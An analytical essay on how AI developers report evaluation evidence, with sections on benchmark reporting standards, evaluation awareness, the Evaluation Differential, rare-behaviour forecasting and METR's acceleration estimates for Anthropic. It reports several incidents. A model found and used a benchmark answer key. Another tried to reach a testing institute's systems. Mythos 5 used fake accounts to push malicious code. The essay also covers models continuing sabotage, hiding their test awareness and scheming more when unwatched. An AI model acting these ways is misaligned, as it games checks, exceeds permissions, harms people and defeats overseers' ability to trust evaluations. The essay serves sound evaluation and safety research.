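In medicine, many guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence (high, moderate, low or very low) separately from the strength of a recommendation (strong or weak). A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence if the disease is deadly and the treatment is fairly harmless. Anthropic made a similar choice when it kept its biology restrictions on Fable 5.1 despite placing the model below the higher weapons threshold. That placement was an uncertain judgment, but the decision to keep the restrictions is easy to defend because, if they are unnecessary, the main harm is inconvenience to biologists. A reader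 who saw only the label "judgment call" might wrongly conclude that the decision was weak too.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence. AI developers would benefit most from this distinction. When Anthropic became less certain about misalignment risk in August, it could have used two scales to keep the likelihood the same and lower the confidence, and readers would have seen at once what had changed.

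The tier is enough for most steps. For the few conclusions that decide whether a model is released, a developer could add a likelihood, a confidence rating and a note on who outside the company has seen the evidence. For example, the entry for a weapons threshold might read: "Below threshold: judgment call, very likely, medium confidence, two outside reviewers saw the full results."

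## Measured results and what they measure

Readers will probably trust a claim labelled "measured result" the way investors trust a Level 1 value. Investors have good reason to, because a Level 1 value is the quoted price of an asset identical to the one they hold. But AI developers can rarely measure directly what they want to know, such as whether a model would help somebody build a weapon or would deceive the people it works for. They can't safely let either happen, so they test a proxy instead.

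AI developers often use quizzes as a stand-in for the ability they want to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed developers' model cards and found that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that does well on these benchmarks knows a lot of biology, but it may not be able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. The score itself may be as reliable as a share price. A claim about laboratory work based on that score is closer to a Level 2 value, which an accountant estimates by adjusting the price of a similar asset for the differences, but there is no agreed way to adjust a benchmark score.

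Even a small change in how a test asks its questions can change a model's score, whereas a share has one closing price. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model chose one correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both pairs of scores are accurate, but someone who saw only the first would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

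### What a score needs to come with

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each. Seven kinds of detail seem essential before a score can count as a measured result:

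| Detail | How a score can mislead without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may have trained the model further after the test |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like an inability |
| Prompts and tools | Poor prompting makes a capable model look weak |
| Number of trials | A model passes more often if it gets more attempts |
| Error range | Readers may mistake luck for progress |
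| Grader | The grader's mistakes look like the model's behaviour |
| Human baseline | Readers can't tell whether 60% is an expert's score or a beginner's |

Some details of how a model was tested take only a few words to report. In one report, SecureBio states that it tested the more recent of two pre-release checkpoints, at the "xhigh" thinking setting, on four benchmarks.

Safeguards can lower a score without making the model less capable. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions on a weapons test, but its safeguards block half of those answers. It would score 40%, but anyone who got around the safeguards would have a model that can score 80%. A biology score from Anthropic's September release would be hard to interpret if the company didn't say whether it tested Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards.

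The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Anthropic once planned to give a model ten attempts at each task, then changed the plan. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the developer made.

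Error ranges are often wider than people expect. One test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answers 60% of 33 questions correctly, the usual 95% interval is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 33) = 0.60 ± 0.17

The model's score on a much longer test of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. With 330 questions, that range would narrow to 55% to 65%.

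A human baseline helps readers interpret a score. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer for developers to imitate, in which the developer registers in advance how it will interpret a model's score. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work.

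Baselines can also mislead. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own other models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took the harder version of the virology test, as Reed and colleagues note, so that comparison overstates the model's performance relative to theirs.

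A report can satisfy every STREAM criterion and still describe poor tests. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they want reports to give outsiders enough detail to notice the flaws. A developer can leave dangerous details out of the report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's confirmation.

### What developers leave out

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. No report satisfied the remaining seven. None of the reports included an example question, fully described how the model was prompted, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

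Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because the companies had different strengths. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues picked these reports from among the most detailed available, so other reports from that time were probably worse. The three companies wrote the reports they picked before STREAM existed, and newer cards may score better. But at least one of the gaps was still open in November 2026, when Mowshowitz had to ask what biology score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold.

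*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines far more results in less depth. Its system, released in June 2026, collects published scores and records which details came with them. It covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It also traces each score to exactly what was measured. In one example, a score of 99.4% claimed for GPT-5 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, was actually for the advanced section of a subset named MATH-500. This is a bit like quoting the price of a different class of share.

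For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. Usually this was the limit on the length of the model's output or the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. When both a model's developer and an outsider had results for it on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied 0.0%.

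These figures partly reflect how the database works. A setting may look missing because nobody copied it from a system card into the sources that Reuel and colleagues use. They also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they look for, but just 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description to draw on, which must have lowered that figure. The contrast between developers and outsiders is harder to explain by gaps in the sources, although it comes from only 180 pairs.

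Outsiders rarely check a score by reporting their own. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published results. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a short test two honest evaluators could differ by that much through luck. Still, disagreement this frequent makes a reported score less useful, as it would a quoted share price.

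A separate scheme has a confusingly similar name, EvalCards. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) filled in a one-page card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model. They found scores for 11 capability benchmarks but nothing to enter under safety evaluations or outside risk assessments.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Better reporting can't fix this problem, and it has no counterpart in share prices. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions. The model guessed from the questions' odd specificity which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it. Its answers were correct, but they weren't evidence of the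 research skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

Several organisations have counted how often models recognise tests. The highest figure is 96%, for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, by a think tank, quotes earlier figures from the same institute. The testers did not all count the same thing:

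| Where | What the testers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified | Internal signs that the model saw a test | 26% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| A test of destructive actions in coding | Internal signs that the model saw a test | 16% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Real conversations with Claude | Internal signs that the model saw a test | Under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
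| An alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | The model put its awareness into words | About 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| UK AISI's tests of Opus 4.6 | The model correctly identified a test | 80% | IAPS |
| UK AISI's tests of Opus 4.6 | The model disclosed that it was aware of a test | 2.3% | IAPS |
| Anthropic's behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2 | A judge linked awareness to a choice the model made | 43% | cheema |
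| UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5.2 | The model considered that it might be in an alignment test | 96% | UK AISI |

The awareness figures of 9% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Mythos 5.2 can't be compared directly, because the first counts suspicions the model put into words in one company's test, while the second counts cases where the model considered the possibility in a government institute's test. Comparisons within a single method are safer, and they show a rise. The 80% for Opus 4.6 was up from 72% for its predecessor, while disclosure fell from 11% to 2.3%. In Anthropic's audit, the figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

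The fall in disclosure is the more worrying change because it makes awareness harder to notice from what a model writes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December post, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

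The 96% figure means that UK AISI could hardly ever run these tests without the model at least considering that it was in one. It doesn't show whether the model was sure, whether it behaved any better as a result, or how often it has the same thought during ordinary work. If the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, and acted on the suspicion in the same way, awareness would not make the test results unrepresentative. Anthropic's internal readings are more helpful because they also cover real conversations, and the contrast between 26% and under 1% suggests that its models can often tell tests from real use.

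Models' awareness of being tested also makes good results hard to explain. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either improved training or the newer models' greater awareness of being tested could have produced the same scores.

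Apollo Research examined early versions of Opus 4.6 and saw so much evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it is being tested) that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic goes less far in its August risk report, which lists as one limitation of its argument that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

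### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the effect of the test setting on a model's behaviour the Evaluation Differential, or ED:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a model does something in settings that look like tests. P_D is how often it does the same thing in settings that look like ordinary use, with the same tasks and scoring. ED is P_T minus P_D. If a model lies in 5% of test conversations and 8% of ordinary ones, its ED for lying is −3 percentage points. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model could have a large ED for deception and an ED of zero for arithmetic.

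An average score can't reveal ED. To prove this, Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two models that a tester runs half the time in test-like settings and half the time in ordinary-looking ones:

| | Test-like settings | Ordinary settings | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Someone who sees only the 50% can't tell A from B. Developers may be in a worse position, because if they run a test only in test-like settings, they learn nothing about P_D. More trials in those settings don't help. A rate of 5% measured over 10,000 independent trials has a margin of error of only about 0.4 percentage points, but that margin applies to P_T, not P_D.

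Claims that a model stays below some limit are especially exposed. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in deployment. If ED is −20 points, then:

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

In this example, the model appears to be well within the limit, but its deployment rate is two and a half times the limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues assumed the 20-point gap between the test and deployment rates to show how the arithmetic works, so the example is not evidence that any real model behaves this way. It is more useful for finding the break-even point. The claim fails if the deployment rate is more than five points above the test rate. A developer could print that margin next to the score so that readers can judge whether a larger gap is plausible.

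Experimental evidence indicates that awareness of being tested can produce good behaviour in tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that a model's covert behaviour increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. These experiments show that the reasoning affects behaviour, but they don't supply a value for ED, because a test remains quite different from ordinary use even when the model isn't thinking about being tested.

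The setting can also affect a model's behaviour without the model being aware of a test. UK AISI found a 24-point gap in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, between prompts phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways.

To measure ED, an auditor would have to rerun the tasks in a setting that resembles real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call their procedure for this TRACE. People first try to tell the two settings apart, and the auditor then removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. Outsiders could do much of this with ordinary access to the model.

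The realistic setting is hard to build because a model may notice cues that people miss, and some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests. Under TRACE, an auditor who can't construct a defensible comparison classes the claim about deployment as undetermined. So far Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the procedure only to published incidents, without running new tests, so nobody knows how often auditors would reach that result.

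### Narrow claims that survive

A developer could fairly reply that a score was never meant to prove so much. It remains sound evidence for a narrow claim about the tested conditions, and a gap between tests and deployment doesn't make that claim false. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, and they sort claims by how well they hold up when a gap exists:

| Claim | What a gap does to it |
|---|---|
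| The model can do this under the tested conditions | Nothing |
| The model does this no more often in real use than in the test | It holds if the test setting makes the behaviour more likely |
| The model does this in 5% of real use | The score limits the plausible range but doesn't support the exact figure |
| The model stays below 10% in real use | The claim may be false even though the test looks fine |

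The claims that hold up cover much of what people worry about. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test without copying it from an answer key, it can write one. Testing a model with its safeguards off and experts prompting it may also give a reasonable upper limit on what ordinary users could get from it.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model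 says about simulations. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake after release.

Low scores and good behaviour are much weaker evidence. Comparing a model's score with the undergraduate baseline in STREAM's sample answer can rule out a dangerous skill only if the model was trying to answer correctly, and the score alone doesn't establish that.

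UK AISI worded one such result carefully. After testing whether several Claude models would sabotage AI safety research, it reported no unprompted sabotage "in any of the models we tested". In a second test, which placed models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. UK AISI added that its methods were still in development and that evaluation awareness was increasing.

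A finding that a behaviour never occurred still needs an error range. If the behaviour doesn't appear in n independent trials, its true rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean trials, the model might still continue the sabotage up to about 1% of the time. This limit applies only to work that resembles the test, so a developer who wants to make a promise about its customers' projects has to argue separately that those projects are similar enough.

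## Extrapolations and how to disclose their assumptions

Developers run a few hundred trials because they want to say something about millions of conversations, or about a model they haven't built yet. Any such claim goes beyond the tested cases, and it relies on an assumption that the test did not check:

| Extrapolation | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From a test to deployment | The model lied in 5% of test conversations, so it will lie to customers about 5% of the time | Customers' requests resemble the test, and the model behaves the same way in both settings |
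| From a small sample to a very large one | The model gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 queries, so it will give few in 100 million | The worst requests in real use are not much worse than the worst in the sample |
| From tested models to later ones | Recent models improved at a steady pace, so the next one will too | Whatever produced the trend will continue |

A single claim can depend on all of these assumptions. If a developer promises that its next model will almost never help a customer make a weapon, it is extrapolating to a new setting, a larger scale and a different model. Labeling the claim an "extrapolation" would be correct but not very informative unless the developer also stated the assumptions.

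### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 300 failures in 100,000 uses. A developer can lower that figure by running more trials, but it can't run as many as its customers will.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Anthropic, 2025) gets more information from the same sample by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour, as well as recording whether the model misbehaved. Most queries have a tiny chance and a few have a much larger one, so the risk in deployment comes mostly from those few. The more queries a model receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be.

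The researchers found that this worsening follows a power law:

ln p(n) = −c × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst query in a typical set of n queries, ln is the natural logarithm, and c and k are positive constants fitted to the sample. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the query that marks the top 1% has a 0.01% chance. The forecast then looks like this:

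| Number of queries | ln p | Chance for the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A developer can check such a forecast before release by comparing it with the results of a much larger set of queries that were not used to fit it. The researchers did this, and their forecasts predicted how several undesirable behaviours would emerge at query volumes up to 1,000 times larger than the sample.

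The forecast is sensitive to the few highest measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a 0.2% chance instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. Fitting the curve to several of the worst queries makes the forecast steadier. The forecast also assumes that the sample comes from the same mix of queries as real use. This assumption is harder to deal with, because people who want a dangerous answer don't choose their questions at random. A developer that publishes a forecast like this should therefore report where the queries came from and how far the result moves if the few highest measurements change.

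### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic depends on an extrapolation between models. It also contains a measured result and a judgment call, and the three are easy to confuse. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released.

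Anthropic combines those measured scores into an index called AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier rate.

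The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models. It also assumes a particular distribution of difficulty across benchmark tasks. When METR changed that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

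How fast models appear to improve depends on what we assume about the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose a company's best model scores 70% on a benchmark one year, 80% the next and 90% the year after. If the tasks are evenly spread from easy to hard, the company has made the same progress in both years. But if most tasks are of medium difficulty and only a few are very hard, the second ten-point rise takes a larger gain in skill than the first. A common way to allow for this is to use the log odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale the first rise is 0.54 and the second is 0.81, so the same scores now show progress speeding up by a factor of 1.5. The assumption about difficulty matters more as benchmarks saturate, because the result then depends mostly on the few tasks that models still fail.

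The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's own estimate had been at least 1.5 in one September system card and about 1.7 in a later one. The estimate reached 1.9 once METR added the newest internal models.

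Some readers drew different lines through the same points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of brief LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) suggests a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump with a smaller change in slope fits the chart fairly well.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
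|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Before METR added the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A jump with Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 |

This is roughly what a sensitivity disclosure would look like. Readers can see from it that progress has probably sped up, since every figure is above 1, but that the data aren't enough to show whether it has doubled. Like most such disclosures in company accounts, though, it mostly varies one assumption at a time.

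The comparison period also needs to be disclosed. METR measured the earlier rate over the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledges may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold instead uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, an estimate of 1.9 becomes 1.7.

### The judgments on top of the trend

METR's headline conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. "About twice" is a judgment call rather than a rounded calculation. Most of the team reached it by weighing the fitted trend against interviews and internal evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, and they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,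 2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions the restriction to well-specified tasks only further down.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree on how much of the speedup comes from AI. The 80% figure therefore belongs in the judgment tier, and it would be safer to quote METR's other wording, "a majority".

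A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic may have had the same one-time improvement as OpenAI, a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page dating from 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the industry's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's models produced that change, while Anthropic's showed no speedup until late 2025. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of October 2026. It also leads to a different forecast, because a one-time improvement would leave the new pace steady, whereas AI that increasingly helps to build its successors could make progress faster still. Results from the next few models should help show which explanation is right.

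Cotra extrapolates further, from the speed of progress to the speed of researchers. If overall progress has doubled while computing power has grown at its usual rate, improvements to algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to those improvements:

rate of improvement ∝ labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

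If computing power stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report from their internal models.

Cotra states these assumptions, so anyone can change them. With an exponent for labour of 0.7, the range of four to nine becomes 2.7 to 4.8, and with an exponent of 0.3 it becomes 10 to 39. The agreement with the staff's figure is therefore weak support for the calculation, particularly as that figure comes from informal Slack polls that METR treats as very loose evidence.

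Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had used a different method in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa states at the top of the note that the assumptions and conclusion are personal opinions, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. System cards could easily include a similar two-sentence disclosure.

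### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both statements are consistent with an actual speedup of 1.3 times.

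METR read a private version of the report, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

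The public wording was defensible as a best guess, since Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nothing in METR's later work suggests that anyone can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely, so Anthropic could have been on either side. A bank that can recall a loan when a company's debts reach twice its earnings would want to know that the ratio was 1.97, not just that it was below 2.

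Anthropic could have disclosed the sensitivity in two sentences: "One of our main indicators implies a factor of 1.97. We think this is more likely too high than too low, but we may already have passed 2." Readers would have learned the estimate, the likely direction of its error, and that a small change would reverse the conclusion.

Confidentiality is not a strong reason for leaving this out. Competitors can't learn how to train a better model from a single ratio. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November review, but the 1.97 still appeared.

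Four details seem worth requiring for any extrapolation used to decide whether a model crosses a threshold: the central estimate, the range under other reasonable assumptions, the distance to the threshold, and the assumption most likely to reverse the conclusion. Epoch AI already does part of this when it studies trends. For *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it prepared its data in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large developers, and reported that its broad conclusions held in all four.

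Such checks can also strengthen a claim. METR publishes another trend, the "time horizon", which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time they take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. A reader who knew this could doubt a claim that a model handles ten-hour tasks and still rely on the doubling time.

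Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. An error like this, which is larger in some parts of the scale than in others, can make progress appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration.

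### Comparing predictions with outcomes

However carefully a company discloses its assumptions, the best way to test its estimates is to compare them with what happens later, which is called back-testing. In accounting, this can be done when the company sells the asset. If a fund reports a private stake at $5 million in December and sells it for $4 million in March, either the stake lost value in between or the December value was too high. One sale proves little, but a fund whose assets repeatedly sell for 20% less than their reported value has a problem with its estimates.

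Banks check their risk models' estimates against actual losses daily. If a model estimates the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, that means two or three days in a typical year of 250. Ten such days would be strong evidence that the model is wrong.

OpenAI has built something similar for the behaviour of its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new model continue past conversations from real use, and they use the rate at which it misbehaves to predict the rate after release. Once the model is public, they measure the rate in real conversations the same way and compare it with the prediction. Because the prompts come from real use, the new model also has few clues that it is being tested.

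According to OpenAI, the method improved its estimates of undesired behaviour across several releases in the GPT-5 series and helped it find new forms of misalignment before release. This is an advance on the power-law forecasts, which relied on an assumption about deployment because they could be checked against more test queries but not against customers' actual use. The new estimates can be compared with behaviour in deployment and shown to be wrong.

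A good result would still leave gaps. The prediction and the later check use the same method for spotting misbehaviour, so if it misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times and the prediction will look accurate. The conversations also come from people using an older model, and a more capable one may attract different requests. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would turn up only about three times in three million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues accept that their method leaves a sample-size problem and an auditing problem, though both are easier to work on than the question of whether a test resembles real life.

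Developers can also use new models' scores to back-test a trend. In September, for example, Anthropic inferred that progress had not sped up again since a one-off jump. Two months later, METR had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these fitted a lasting acceleration better than a single jump. Anthropic's method was reasonable for the data it used, but its conclusion did not hold once there were a few more data points. The next system card could usefully have included a line comparing the old projection with the new scores.

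Sometimes the outcome is too uncertain to show whether a forecast was accurate. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast looks much too low against METR's main estimate of 1.9, but the true figure could be as low as 1.1 under some of the assumptions about task difficulty that METR considered. A back-test needs an outcome that people can measure better than they could predict it, such as a sale price or a count of incidents.

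### Why catastrophic risks escape the test

Estimates of catastrophic risk are rarely back-tested, mainly because years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about which estimate is right. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without one is 90% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is. Someone who initially gave both experts equal credence would still give the first about 48% after ten such years, even though the estimates differ by a factor of ten. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be much use.

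Each of these estimates also applies for far less than ten years. Developers replace their models every few months and change the safeguards at the same time, so each estimate covers a different system. If a company predicts a high risk and restricts the model, the restriction may prevent a disaster, so the absence of one doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. By contrast, an investor who decides not to buy an asset can still look up what it later sold for.

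Hidden misalignment is a further problem, because a developer would see a period without incidents whether the model were safe or waiting for a better opportunity.

Developers can still back-test the intermediate steps behind the final estimate. An argument that catastrophic risk is low usually implies predictions about less serious events, such as how often monitors will miss a deliberately planted attack, how many times agents will exceed their permissions in the next quarter, or how well the next model will score. Anthropic could list a few of these predictions in each risk report and give the results in the next. Repeated failures would be a good reason to doubt the estimate of catastrophic risk before any disaster occurred. Accurate predictions would not prove the estimate right, since a company might predict small incidents well and still misjudge large ones.

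## Judgment calls and how they are reported

When no test or trend can settle a question, developers often ask their own staff. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's safety policy at the time required a written case that the company had identified and dealt with the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals.

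Most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher had saturated. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, though only with an experimental setup. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work. The company therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

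### The survey of 16 employees

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the first answers from the system card. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, shows how they changed:

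| Answer | At first | After Anthropic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below a 50% chance) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted all five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

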